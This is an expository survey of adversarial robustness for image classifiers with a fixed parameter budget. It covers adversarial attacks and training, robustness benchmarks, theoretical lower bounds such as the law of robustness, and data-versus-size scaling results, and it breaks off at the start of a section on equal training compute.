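# Achieving adversarial robustness without increasing parameter count

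## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and what is held fixed

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way have almost none. Larger networks are usually more robust than smaller ones with the same training, so the most direct way to get robustness is to add parameters, the learned numbers (or weights) that determine what a network computes. But every extra parameter takes up memory wherever the network runs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a network of fixed size more robust, by changing its training loss, its training data or the arrangement of its layers, or by having it learn from a larger network. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

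### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed test images by amounts too small to see and found that they could switch a network's prediction almost at will. The same images also tended to fool networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images, so the weakness could not be specific to one set of weights. MIT CSAIL's *lecture 11* shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after invisible noise is added. Some altered images still fool a network after being printed and photographed.

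Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that is mostly arithmetic. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel: 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker may change each number by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every product then moves in the same direction, and the score shifts by

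$$w^\top\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)-w^\top x=\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

If every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image), the shift is 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. An image that scored a fairly confident −0.9 is now classified as a cat. Noise of the same size with random signs typically shifts the score by only about 0.017, because the products mostly cancel. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each pixel stays the same size.

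Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they treated the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) as linear near the image and moved every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raised it. This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs only one gradient computation. It made one of their deep networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits.

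The linear account is only an approximation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed networks' outputs along the FGSM direction and found significantly more non-linearity than in random directions. Many tiny changes to the input can still add up to a large change in the output, but a single straight step may miss the most damaging input within the allowed distance, so an attacker has good reason to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

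### Threat models and robust accuracy

A network can only be robust against a particular set of attacks, which a threat model defines. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the image-classification literature, the goal is usually to cause any wrong answer. Researchers assume the attacker knows everything, including the network's weights (the "white-box" setting), because a defender can't count on the method staying secret.

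The attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. This means the change $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, where the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in $\delta$. The usual $\epsilon$ is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. Some work instead limits the $\ell_2$ norm, the overall length of $\delta$, which lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

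Real attackers do not have to keep their changes within 8/255 per pixel. Carlini and colleagues concede that this sort of threat model is highly limited, but argue that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. This threat model is also precise enough that a claim of robustness can be falsified.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Ideally, an image would count as robust only if the network classified it correctly for every allowed $\delta$, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack instead, which may miss harmful changes that exist. The result is an upper bound on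 the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is, so the figure means little unless the attack is named.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

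$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no image would have a harmful change within the limit, regardless of how an attacker searched for one.

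Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows which way to move each pixel to raise the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps.

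With common CIFAR-10 settings, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also use, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random change of at most 8/255 to every pixel value.
2. With the weights frozen, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then apply the projection. A pixel that has drifted 9/255 from its original goes back to 8/255.
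3. Do this ten times in all.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower it.

The trainer then discards the attacked images. The weights will have changed by the next time the same photograph comes up, so PGD has to compute a new attack from scratch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

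Changing a network's weights also changes which attack is worst, so training on the attacked image might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst point gives a valid direction for lowering it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold here, because the networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so they rely on experiments. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were nearly the same every time. FGSM, a one-step attack, needs less computation than PGD, but at large $\epsilon$, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD.

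The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by about eight points.

The size of the network also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. They suggest a geometric explanation, which is that a robust classifier has to separate small boxes around the data points rather than just the points themselves, and this can require a much more complicated boundary.

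### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A badly chosen step size in PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to require no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

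The first attack is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. The second uses the same procedure with a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of a chosen rival and divides by the spread among the top scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

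This variety exists largely because of gradient masking, which happens when a defence defeats gradient-based attacks by making the gradients useless, without making the model robust. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause it. The predictions don't change, but the network becomes so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists other causes, including randomness inside the network and very long chains of computation. The reported robustness of many published defences has turned out to be the result of weak attacks or masked gradients.

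RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built around AutoAttack. It lists each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture and any use of extra data. If another attack reduces a model's robust accuracy further, the leaderboard lists that lower figure too. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track and 30 on ImageNet. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 track ranges from 73.71% for the top entry to 0.0% for a network with ordinary training, which has 94.78% clean accuracy.

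Croce and colleagues' benchmark excludes models whose gradients are zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard attack tests these reliably. A method that gets its robustness from heavy optimisation during classification therefore needs a separate evaluation.

### What stays fixed

"Without increasing parameter count" means that the deployed network's parameter budget, the number of learned weights it holds when it classifies an image, stays the same. Almost anything else may change. Training can take longer or use more images, including images from a generative model. A small network can learn to imitate a larger one that is not deployed. The designer can rearrange the layers or have the network do more arithmetic per image. Each of these changes takes resources that a parameter count doesn't measure.

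What is held fixed causes the most confusion. Two networks can have the same number of parameters but very different numbers of FLOPs (floating-point operations), which measure the arithmetic a network does on one input. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) gave three networks the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10. All three are WideResNets (WRN), the usual image network in this field. The first number in a network's name is its number of layers, the second is a width factor, and "R" marks a design with a slimmed-down final stage.

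| Network | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 51.97% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.23% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.63% |

WRN-34-R scores 1.3 points higher than WRN-34-12 with the same number of parameters, but it uses about as many FLOPs as WRN-46-14, a network almost twice its size. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so each weight requires more arithmetic when the image is larger. In these networks, the image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions in the first stage and 8 × 8 = 64 in the last, so a weight in the first stage requires sixteen times as much arithmetic as one in the last. Moving weights to earlier stages therefore increases computation without changing the parameter count.

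The advantage of size is easiest to see when networks of different sizes are trained with the same recipe. RobustBench lists two networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained in 2021 with a million synthetic images each. WRN-28-10, with 36.5 million parameters, reaches 60.75% accuracy under AutoAttack. WRN-70-16, with about seven times as many parameters (267 million), reaches 64.25%, 3.5 points higher.

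Training can make a much larger difference than that. For a WRN-34-10 trained without extra data, the leaderboard lists 44.04% with Mądry and colleagues' original method and 58.04% with a method from 2022. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured 49.5% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer with 22.8 million parameters and 40.0% for a WideResNet with 68.9 million, though the two models differ in both design and training.

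Comparisons across training recipes can mislead, however, because a better recipe usually helps the large network too. A small network that matches last year's large one is useful to whoever has to deploy it, but the gap between the two sizes may be unchanged. Evaluations of any method that keeps the parameter budget fixed should therefore measure how much of the larger network's advantage it recovers when both networks are trained equally well. They should also report how much extra data, training compute or inference compute the method needs to do so, and whether it needs a teacher network.

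## Theoretical lower bounds on the size of a robust network

A small network can match a larger one's robustness only if some setting of its weights is robust enough. The best-known theorem on how many parameters this takes is the law of robustness, from Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Roughly, a network with few parameters can memorise noisy training data, but its output must then change sharply in response to some small changes in its input. Memorising the data without these sharp changes takes many more parameters.

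### The law of robustness

The law measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can multiply a change in its input. Suppose a network scores cats +1 and dogs −1 and classifies each image by the sign of its score. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 2, an attacker has to move a cat image by at least 1/2 to bring its score to zero. If the constant is 20, a distance of 1/20 may be enough. Distances are Euclidean, on a scale where a typical input has a length of about 1.

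The training set has $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each, with labels between −1 and 1 that are partly random. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a label once the input is known, so no function can have a smaller expected squared error on new data. With high probability over the choice of training set, every function $f$ that a model with $p$ parameters can compute satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\gamma\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\tilde\Omega\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\Big).$$

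The margin $\gamma$ is how far the training error lies below the noise level $\sigma^2$, and $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. A function's training error can fall well below $\sigma^2$ only if the function memorises some of the randomness in the labels. About $n$ parameters are ordinarily enough to do this, just as $n$ unknowns are enough to solve $n$ equations, but memorising the labels smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant near 1, takes about $nd$ parameters.

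CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1 for a network with 154 million parameters. Cutting the network to $nd/100$, or 1.54 million parameters, raises the bound to $\sqrt{100}=10$, and the guaranteed minimum distance an attacker must move an image shrinks from 1 to at most 0.1. With 50,000 parameters, one per image, the bound is about 55. Because the bound depends on the square root of the parameter count, it is only 2.7 times smaller for WRN-70-16 than for WRN-28-10, even though WRN-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters.

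### Isoperimetry and the proof

The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry. A distribution satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function $f$ with a finite Lipschitz constant and every $t\ge 0$,

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2}\Big).$$

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of a high-dimensional random input is nearly constant. For example, the first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With $c=1$, this coordinate is more than 0.1 from zero less than once in two million draws. Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on cubes, and some curved surfaces also satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem allows mixtures of such distributions, which could represent the classes of a dataset.

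The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and the function has to fit them exactly.

1. Fix one function $f$ before drawing any data. Its average value is either at most 0 or at least 0. Say it is at most 0. To fit a point labelled +1, $f$ must then be at least 1 above its average there.
2. By isoperimetry, a random input lands in such a place with probability of order $\exp(-d/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2)$. About half of the $n$ points have the label +1, and they are independent, so $f$ fits all of them with probability of order $\exp(-nd/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2)$. (Constants inside the exponent are left out.)
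3. Count the functions that the model can compute. Nearly equal weights give nearly equal functions, so it is enough to consider weights on a fine grid. If each weight has 1,000 possible values, there are $1000^p$ functions, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to $p$.
4. The chance that at least one function fits is at most the number of functions times the chance for each, which is roughly $\exp(p-nd/\mathrm{Lip}^2)$. Unless $p$ is at least about $nd/\mathrm{Lip}^2$, almost certainly none of them fits. Rearranging gives $\mathrm{Lip}\ge\sqrt{nd/p}$.

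For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a function's error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the random part of the labels, and they bound the probability of that correlation. Their argument covers every setting of the weights at once, so it applies whether the weights come from adversarial training, a teacher network or chance.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that is zero almost everywhere, with a smooth bump at each training point whose height matches the label. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps can be wide and gentle. Storing the points and their labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. Projecting the data onto fewer dimensions first gives a smaller, steeper function that matches the bound for lower $p$. Such functions only memorize the training data, so they would be useless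 on new images.

### The MNIST and ImageNet estimates

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. Bubeck and Sellke interpret the results as showing that robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10%, or chance level, to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

Multiplying 60,000 by 784 gives 47 million, far above either number. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the relevant dimension is smaller, because images of digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, $nd$ is between about 1 million and 10 million. They conclude that the law predicts the right size much better than the classical rule of one parameter per data point, which they estimate would give on the order of 10,000 parameters.

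That comparison overstates how well the law fits. The jump came at a little over three parameters for each of the 60,000 images. That total is less than a quarter of 900,000, the lowest value of $nd$ in their range. The law fits better only if the relevant size is the one at which robust accuracy levels off, near 3 million.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke multiply 14 million images by an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each image, and get $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had $10^8$ to $10^9$ at the time, so they raise the possibility that good robust models did not exist simply because networks were too small. Their range corresponds to an effective dimension of about 700 to 7,000. But one published estimate they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would reduce the parameter estimate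 to 560 million. They have a reason to distrust such low values, because a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius $r<1$ behaves, for the purposes of isoperimetry, as if its dimension were $d/r^2$. Still, the conclusion that ImageNet networks are too small depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured in the sense relevant to isoperimetry.

Bubeck and Sellke call the exercise highly speculative and list further problems. The noise level of MNIST is unknown, so they assume it equals the error rate of good ordinary models, a couple of percent. The law applies to Euclidean distance, while the experiments limited the change to each pixel, although they expect a similar law to hold there. The law also relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on test images.

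### Possible ways around the law

The first candidate is the label noise. If each label were the brightness of the first pixel, a single weight would fit any number of images perfectly with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The law needs some randomness in the labels to exclude such cases. Real datasets do contain some. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled.

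If training stops once the error reaches the noise level, the network need not memorise the mislabelled images, so the theorem's condition isn't met and the law places no limit on the network. Bubeck and Sellke point this out and note that experiments with early stopping in adversarial training had already confirmed the idea. This is the most useful gap in the law for anyone with a fixed parameter budget. A very small network may be unable to memorise the noise at all, since Wu and colleagues showed that reducing the error to $\gamma$ below the noise level takes about $n\gamma^2$ parameters, whether or not the network is smooth.

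A low effective dimension would also help, but it is a property of the data that the designer can do little to change. If CIFAR-10 images had an effective dimension of 15, $nd$ would be 750,000, far below the parameter count of any network on the RobustBench leaderboard discussed above.

The law can also fail when weights are allowed to be very large. With unlimited precision, a single real number can encode an entire list of functions, so the parameter count would be meaningless. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the number of points. Its activation function is so complicated that they cannot write it down explicitly. However, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves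 that the law holds up to one logarithmic factor, even with arbitrarily large weights, for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear activation. ReLU, the most common activation, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so each neuron puts a crease in the function. If the function's Lipschitz constant is $L$, its slope can change by at most $2L$ at a crease, which limits how large the weights can effectively be when $L$ is small.

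Practical networks store each weight in a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits per weight, $p$ weights can represent at most $2^{32p}$ different functions, and the natural logarithm of this number is about $22p$. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite sets of functions then applies directly, and the resulting bound doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

Distillation and pruning look more promising, because the learning happens in a large network and only a small one is deployed. Bubeck and Sellke cover this case with a version of the theorem for networks in which only $s$ of $p$ possible weights are non-zero and the choice of which to keep may depend on the data. The position of each remaining weight then carries about $\log p$ of extra information. For an original network with 100 million weights, this adds about 18 nats to the 22 from the weight's 32-bit value, and the lower bound falls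 by about a quarter. A student with a fixed, dense architecture gets no such reduction, because it is simply a network with $s$ parameters.

A teacher can still help the student in two ways without contradicting the theorem. It may guide training to better weights than the student would reach without it. A student trained to imitate the teacher's outputs is also less likely to memorise mislabelled images, so its training error may never fall below the noise level.

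### Data that do not satisfy isoperimetry

Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry, so Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ on the Lipschitz constant for any distance metric. This bound falls to 1 at about $n$ parameters, instead of $nd$ under isoperimetry.

Without isoperimetry, the factor of $d$ disappears because the result has to hold even for the easiest distributions. If every image comes from a fixed list of $n$ well-separated pictures, a designer who knows the list can build a smooth bump for each picture into the architecture, and the network needs to learn only one number per picture. Under isoperimetry, an image could be almost anywhere, so the network also has to store each image's location, which takes $d$ numbers.

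Wu and colleagues suggest that a network with about as many parameters as there are data points may be enough for robustness, and they note that about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. Their theorem doesn't establish that so few parameters are enough, because a weaker lower bound doesn't prove that a small network can succeed. They also present the result as confirming an earlier conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks. As Shmalo states it, that conjecture gives a lower bound of $\sqrt{n/m}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. Each neuron has about $d$ weights, so this is equivalent to $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is higher than Wu and colleagues' bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

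von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, explain why some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Any function with outputs between −1 and 1 obeys a basic concentration inequality, however steep it is. A general inequality for Lipschitz functions on inputs of length at most 1 improves on this only when the Lipschitz constant is below 1. For steeper functions, an argument that excluded smooth fits would exclude every other fit too, and there would be nothing left to compare.

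Wu and colleagues also prove that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$, regardless of the number of parameters. As a bounded region fills with more points, points with different labels end up close together, and the function has to change quickly between them. They infer that very large datasets can hurt robustness and that using fewer training images may sometimes help. The theorem doesn't support this advice at realistic dataset sizes, because its constants divide $n^{1/d}$ by at least 768. Even with an effective dimension of 15, the bound exceeds 1 only when there are more than $10^{43}$ images.

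*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound to distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The bound holds with the same constants as long as the parameter count $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61 times the number of training examples $n$. WRN-28-10 has 730 parameters per CIFAR-10 training image, which is outside this range, so only a weaker bound applies to it.

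### Robustness around the training points

The Lipschitz constant measures a network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and there may be no images near that point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its squared gradient is exponentially small on average. An attacker starts from an actual image, so a more direct measure of robustness is whether the network's answer stays the same within some distance of each image.

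Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied this for ReLU networks that must fit any set of $N$ labelled points. Let the separation be half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. A network robustly memorises the data with ratio $\rho$ if it gives the correct label everywhere within $\rho$ times the separation of each training point. At $\rho=1$, regions with different labels would touch, so $\rho$ has to be below 1. The number of parameters must be at least of order

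$$\big(\rho^2\min\{N,d\}+1\big)\,d+\min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\Big\}\sqrt N.$$

They also constructed networks that succeed. For the dimensions of CIFAR-10, leaving out constants and logarithms, their formulas give these numbers:

| Ratio $\rho$ | Parameters necessary | Parameters sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.00000007 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |

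Robustness requires no more parameters than ordinary memorisation at tiny ratios. It requires more at larger ratios, but the gap between the two columns is so wide that the theory barely constrains how many.

The first term of the formula comes from the width of the first layer. Suppose a dataset has one label at the origin and another at each of the $d$ points one unit along an axis. If the first layer has $m<d$ neurons, its output is constant along at least $d-m$ independent directions of the input space. Some axis point lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the subspace spanned by those directions. An attacker can cover that distance by moving both the axis point and the origin, so that the first layer gives the same output for both. Preventing this takes at least $\rho^2d$ neurons, each with $d$ weights in a fully connected layer.

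Convolutional networks can meet this requirement with far fewer parameters. The first layer of a standard WideResNet applies 16 small filters at 1,024 positions, which gives 16,384 outputs from 432 weights. Kim and colleagues count every connection as a separate parameter, so their first term does not apply to such a network.

Their result for tiny ratios shows that about $\sqrt N$ parameters, plus $d$ for the input connections, can memorise the whole dataset. This seems to conflict with the law of robustness, but the parameters need very high precision. Random labels for 50,000 points contain 50,000 bits of information, so about 224 weights would need roughly 224 bits each. Counted in bits, these networks are as large as the dataset, and they are robust only within a minuscule distance of each point.

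### Classifiers and robust test error

Another defect of a classifier's Lipschitz constant is that multiplying all of the network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any answer. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replaced it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Under isoperimetry, if $p$ is at least $n$ and the training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in the class can achieve on new data, the class stability is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. For a network with $nd/100$ parameters, the average distance is then at most about 0.1, again ignoring constants.

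This result is stronger for practical purposes than a bound on the Lipschitz constant, because a few steep places far from the data can't cause a low average. It applies to finite sets of classifiers, which include all networks with weights of fixed precision. For continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for a related quantity, the average size of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant.

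They also trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each had at least 99% training accuracy. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off. On synthetic Gaussian data with a large variance, where isoperimetry is weaker, stability eventually fell as the networks got wider. These networks were trained in the ordinary way, and the CIFAR-10 ones reached only about 50% test accuracy, so the experiments don't show how stable a small network could become with adversarial training.

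*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines how the law relates to robust test error, a question Bubeck and Sellke left open. Its argument starts from the fact that nobody can predict the random part of a new label. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so that $\sigma^2=1$, and a network has a training error of 0.25. If the attacker's maximum distance times the Lipschitz constant is 0.1, the worst-case training error is at most $(0.5+0.1)^2=0.36$, but the worst-case test error is still at least 1. A smooth network that has memorised noise therefore looks much more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

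More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over all smooth functions, their bound has the same order, $n^{1/d}$, as Wu and colleagues' bound. For functions whose worst-case error is small, it also depends on how far the attacker can move the input. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and More and colleagues say that this would change only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The number of parameters a network needs for high robust accuracy on test images is therefore still unknown.

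### What the bounds rule out for a small network

The theorems give different parameter counts because they make different assumptions about the data and define robustness differently.

| Result | Data | Measure of robustness | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetric, noisy labels | Lipschitz constant near 1 | About $nd$ |
| Wu and colleagues | Any bounded inputs, noisy labels | Lipschitz constant near 1 | At least about $n$ |
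| Kim and colleagues | Worst possible dataset, noise not required | Same answer near each training point | From about $d+\sqrt N$ upwards, depending on $\rho$ |
| von Berg and colleagues | Isoperimetric, lowest possible error above zero | Large average distance to a different answer | About $nd$ |
| More and colleagues | Bounded inputs, noisy labels | Worst-case error on new data | No bound on the count |

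Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a network with far fewer than $nd$ parameters cannot both fit isoperimetric training data well below the noise level and stay smooth everywhere, whatever loss function, optimiser or teacher is used to train it. The law doesn't rule out high robust accuracy on test images for a network that doesn't fit the noise, and it gives no numerical upper limit on robust accuracy.

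The law also rules out little at any particular network size, because the proven constants are very loose. Peter gives an explicit floor of $\gamma/512$ times $\sqrt{nd/p}$, reduced further by the logarithmic factor. With $c=1$ and all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that floor exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 150 parameters. The true floor may be much higher, but the law is better evidence of how robustness scales with size than of the limits of a given network.

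Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. As Peter recounts, Bombari and colleagues (2023) studied a simple model with random, untrained features and found that it was not robust at any size. Practical networks can also be far from whatever limit applies to them. Better training alone added 14 points to the robust accuracy of the WRN-34-10 mentioned earlier, so size was not what limited its robustness under the original training.

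## How much robustness extra parameters buy, and how far data can replace them

We can't calculate from these theorems how much robust accuracy a practical network gains from extra parameters, or how much of that gain a small network could get from more training images instead. Bartoldson and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10.

### The experiment and the fitted formula

Eight WideResNets, ranging from WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to WRN-82-16 with 316 million, received the same adversarial training. The training sets contained between 5 and 100 million synthetic images, made by a generative model to imitate CIFAR-10. A training run almost never repeated an image, so a larger dataset also meant longer training.

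The images came in seven levels of quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) ranging from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID is the usual measure of quality and compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower values are better, and zero would be a perfect match.

After 238 training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on test images attacked with PGD-40:

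$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second is the loss from limited data. The last term, $E'$, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Image quality enters through $B'=B(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$ and $E'=E(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$. The fitted constants are $A=6.69$, $\alpha=0.24$, $B=9.89$, $\beta=0.23$, $E=0.48$, $\epsilon=0.16$ and $\zeta=-0.28$. Since $\epsilon$ is positive and $\zeta$ is negative, worse images, which have higher FID, increase $E'$ and make each additional image less useful.

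For a network with 267 million parameters and 100 million images of the highest quality, the three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561. A separate regression converts loss into accuracy, with each 0.01 of loss worth about 0.75 percentage points. It gives this network an accuracy of 70.8%. Accuracy under PGD-40 is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The formula predicted the losses on two levels of image quality that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It fitted the worst images poorly, so they built a second formula in which low quality limits how much extra images can help. The two formulas lead to similar conclusions.

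The first term gives a rough price for being small. These figures follow from the fitted constants:

| Network | Parameters | Size term | Accuracy lost to limited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 6 million | 0.158 | 11.8 points |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 0.102 | 7.7 points |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 0.085 | 6.4 points |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 0.064 | 4.8 points |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 0.059 | 4.4 points |

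Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 is worth 2.9 points. Another sevenfold increase would be worth only about 1.8.

Because the terms are added together, giving two networks the same extra data lowers the data term equally for both and doesn't narrow the gap between them. RobustBench allows a rough check, since it lists three networks of different sizes, each trained with a million synthetic images and again with 100 million. The smallest, PreActResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters.

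| Synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.66% | 60.75% | 64.25% |
| 100 million | 58.63% | 63.44% | 66.11% |

Using a hundred times as many images raised AutoAttack accuracy by two to three points at every size. The gap between the smallest and largest networks narrowed from 7.6 points to 7.5, and the gap between the two WideResNets narrowed from 3.5 to 2.7. The two rows come from different papers, so small differences between them may not mean much, but the results give little support to the idea that data alone makes size irrelevant.

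### Equal training compute

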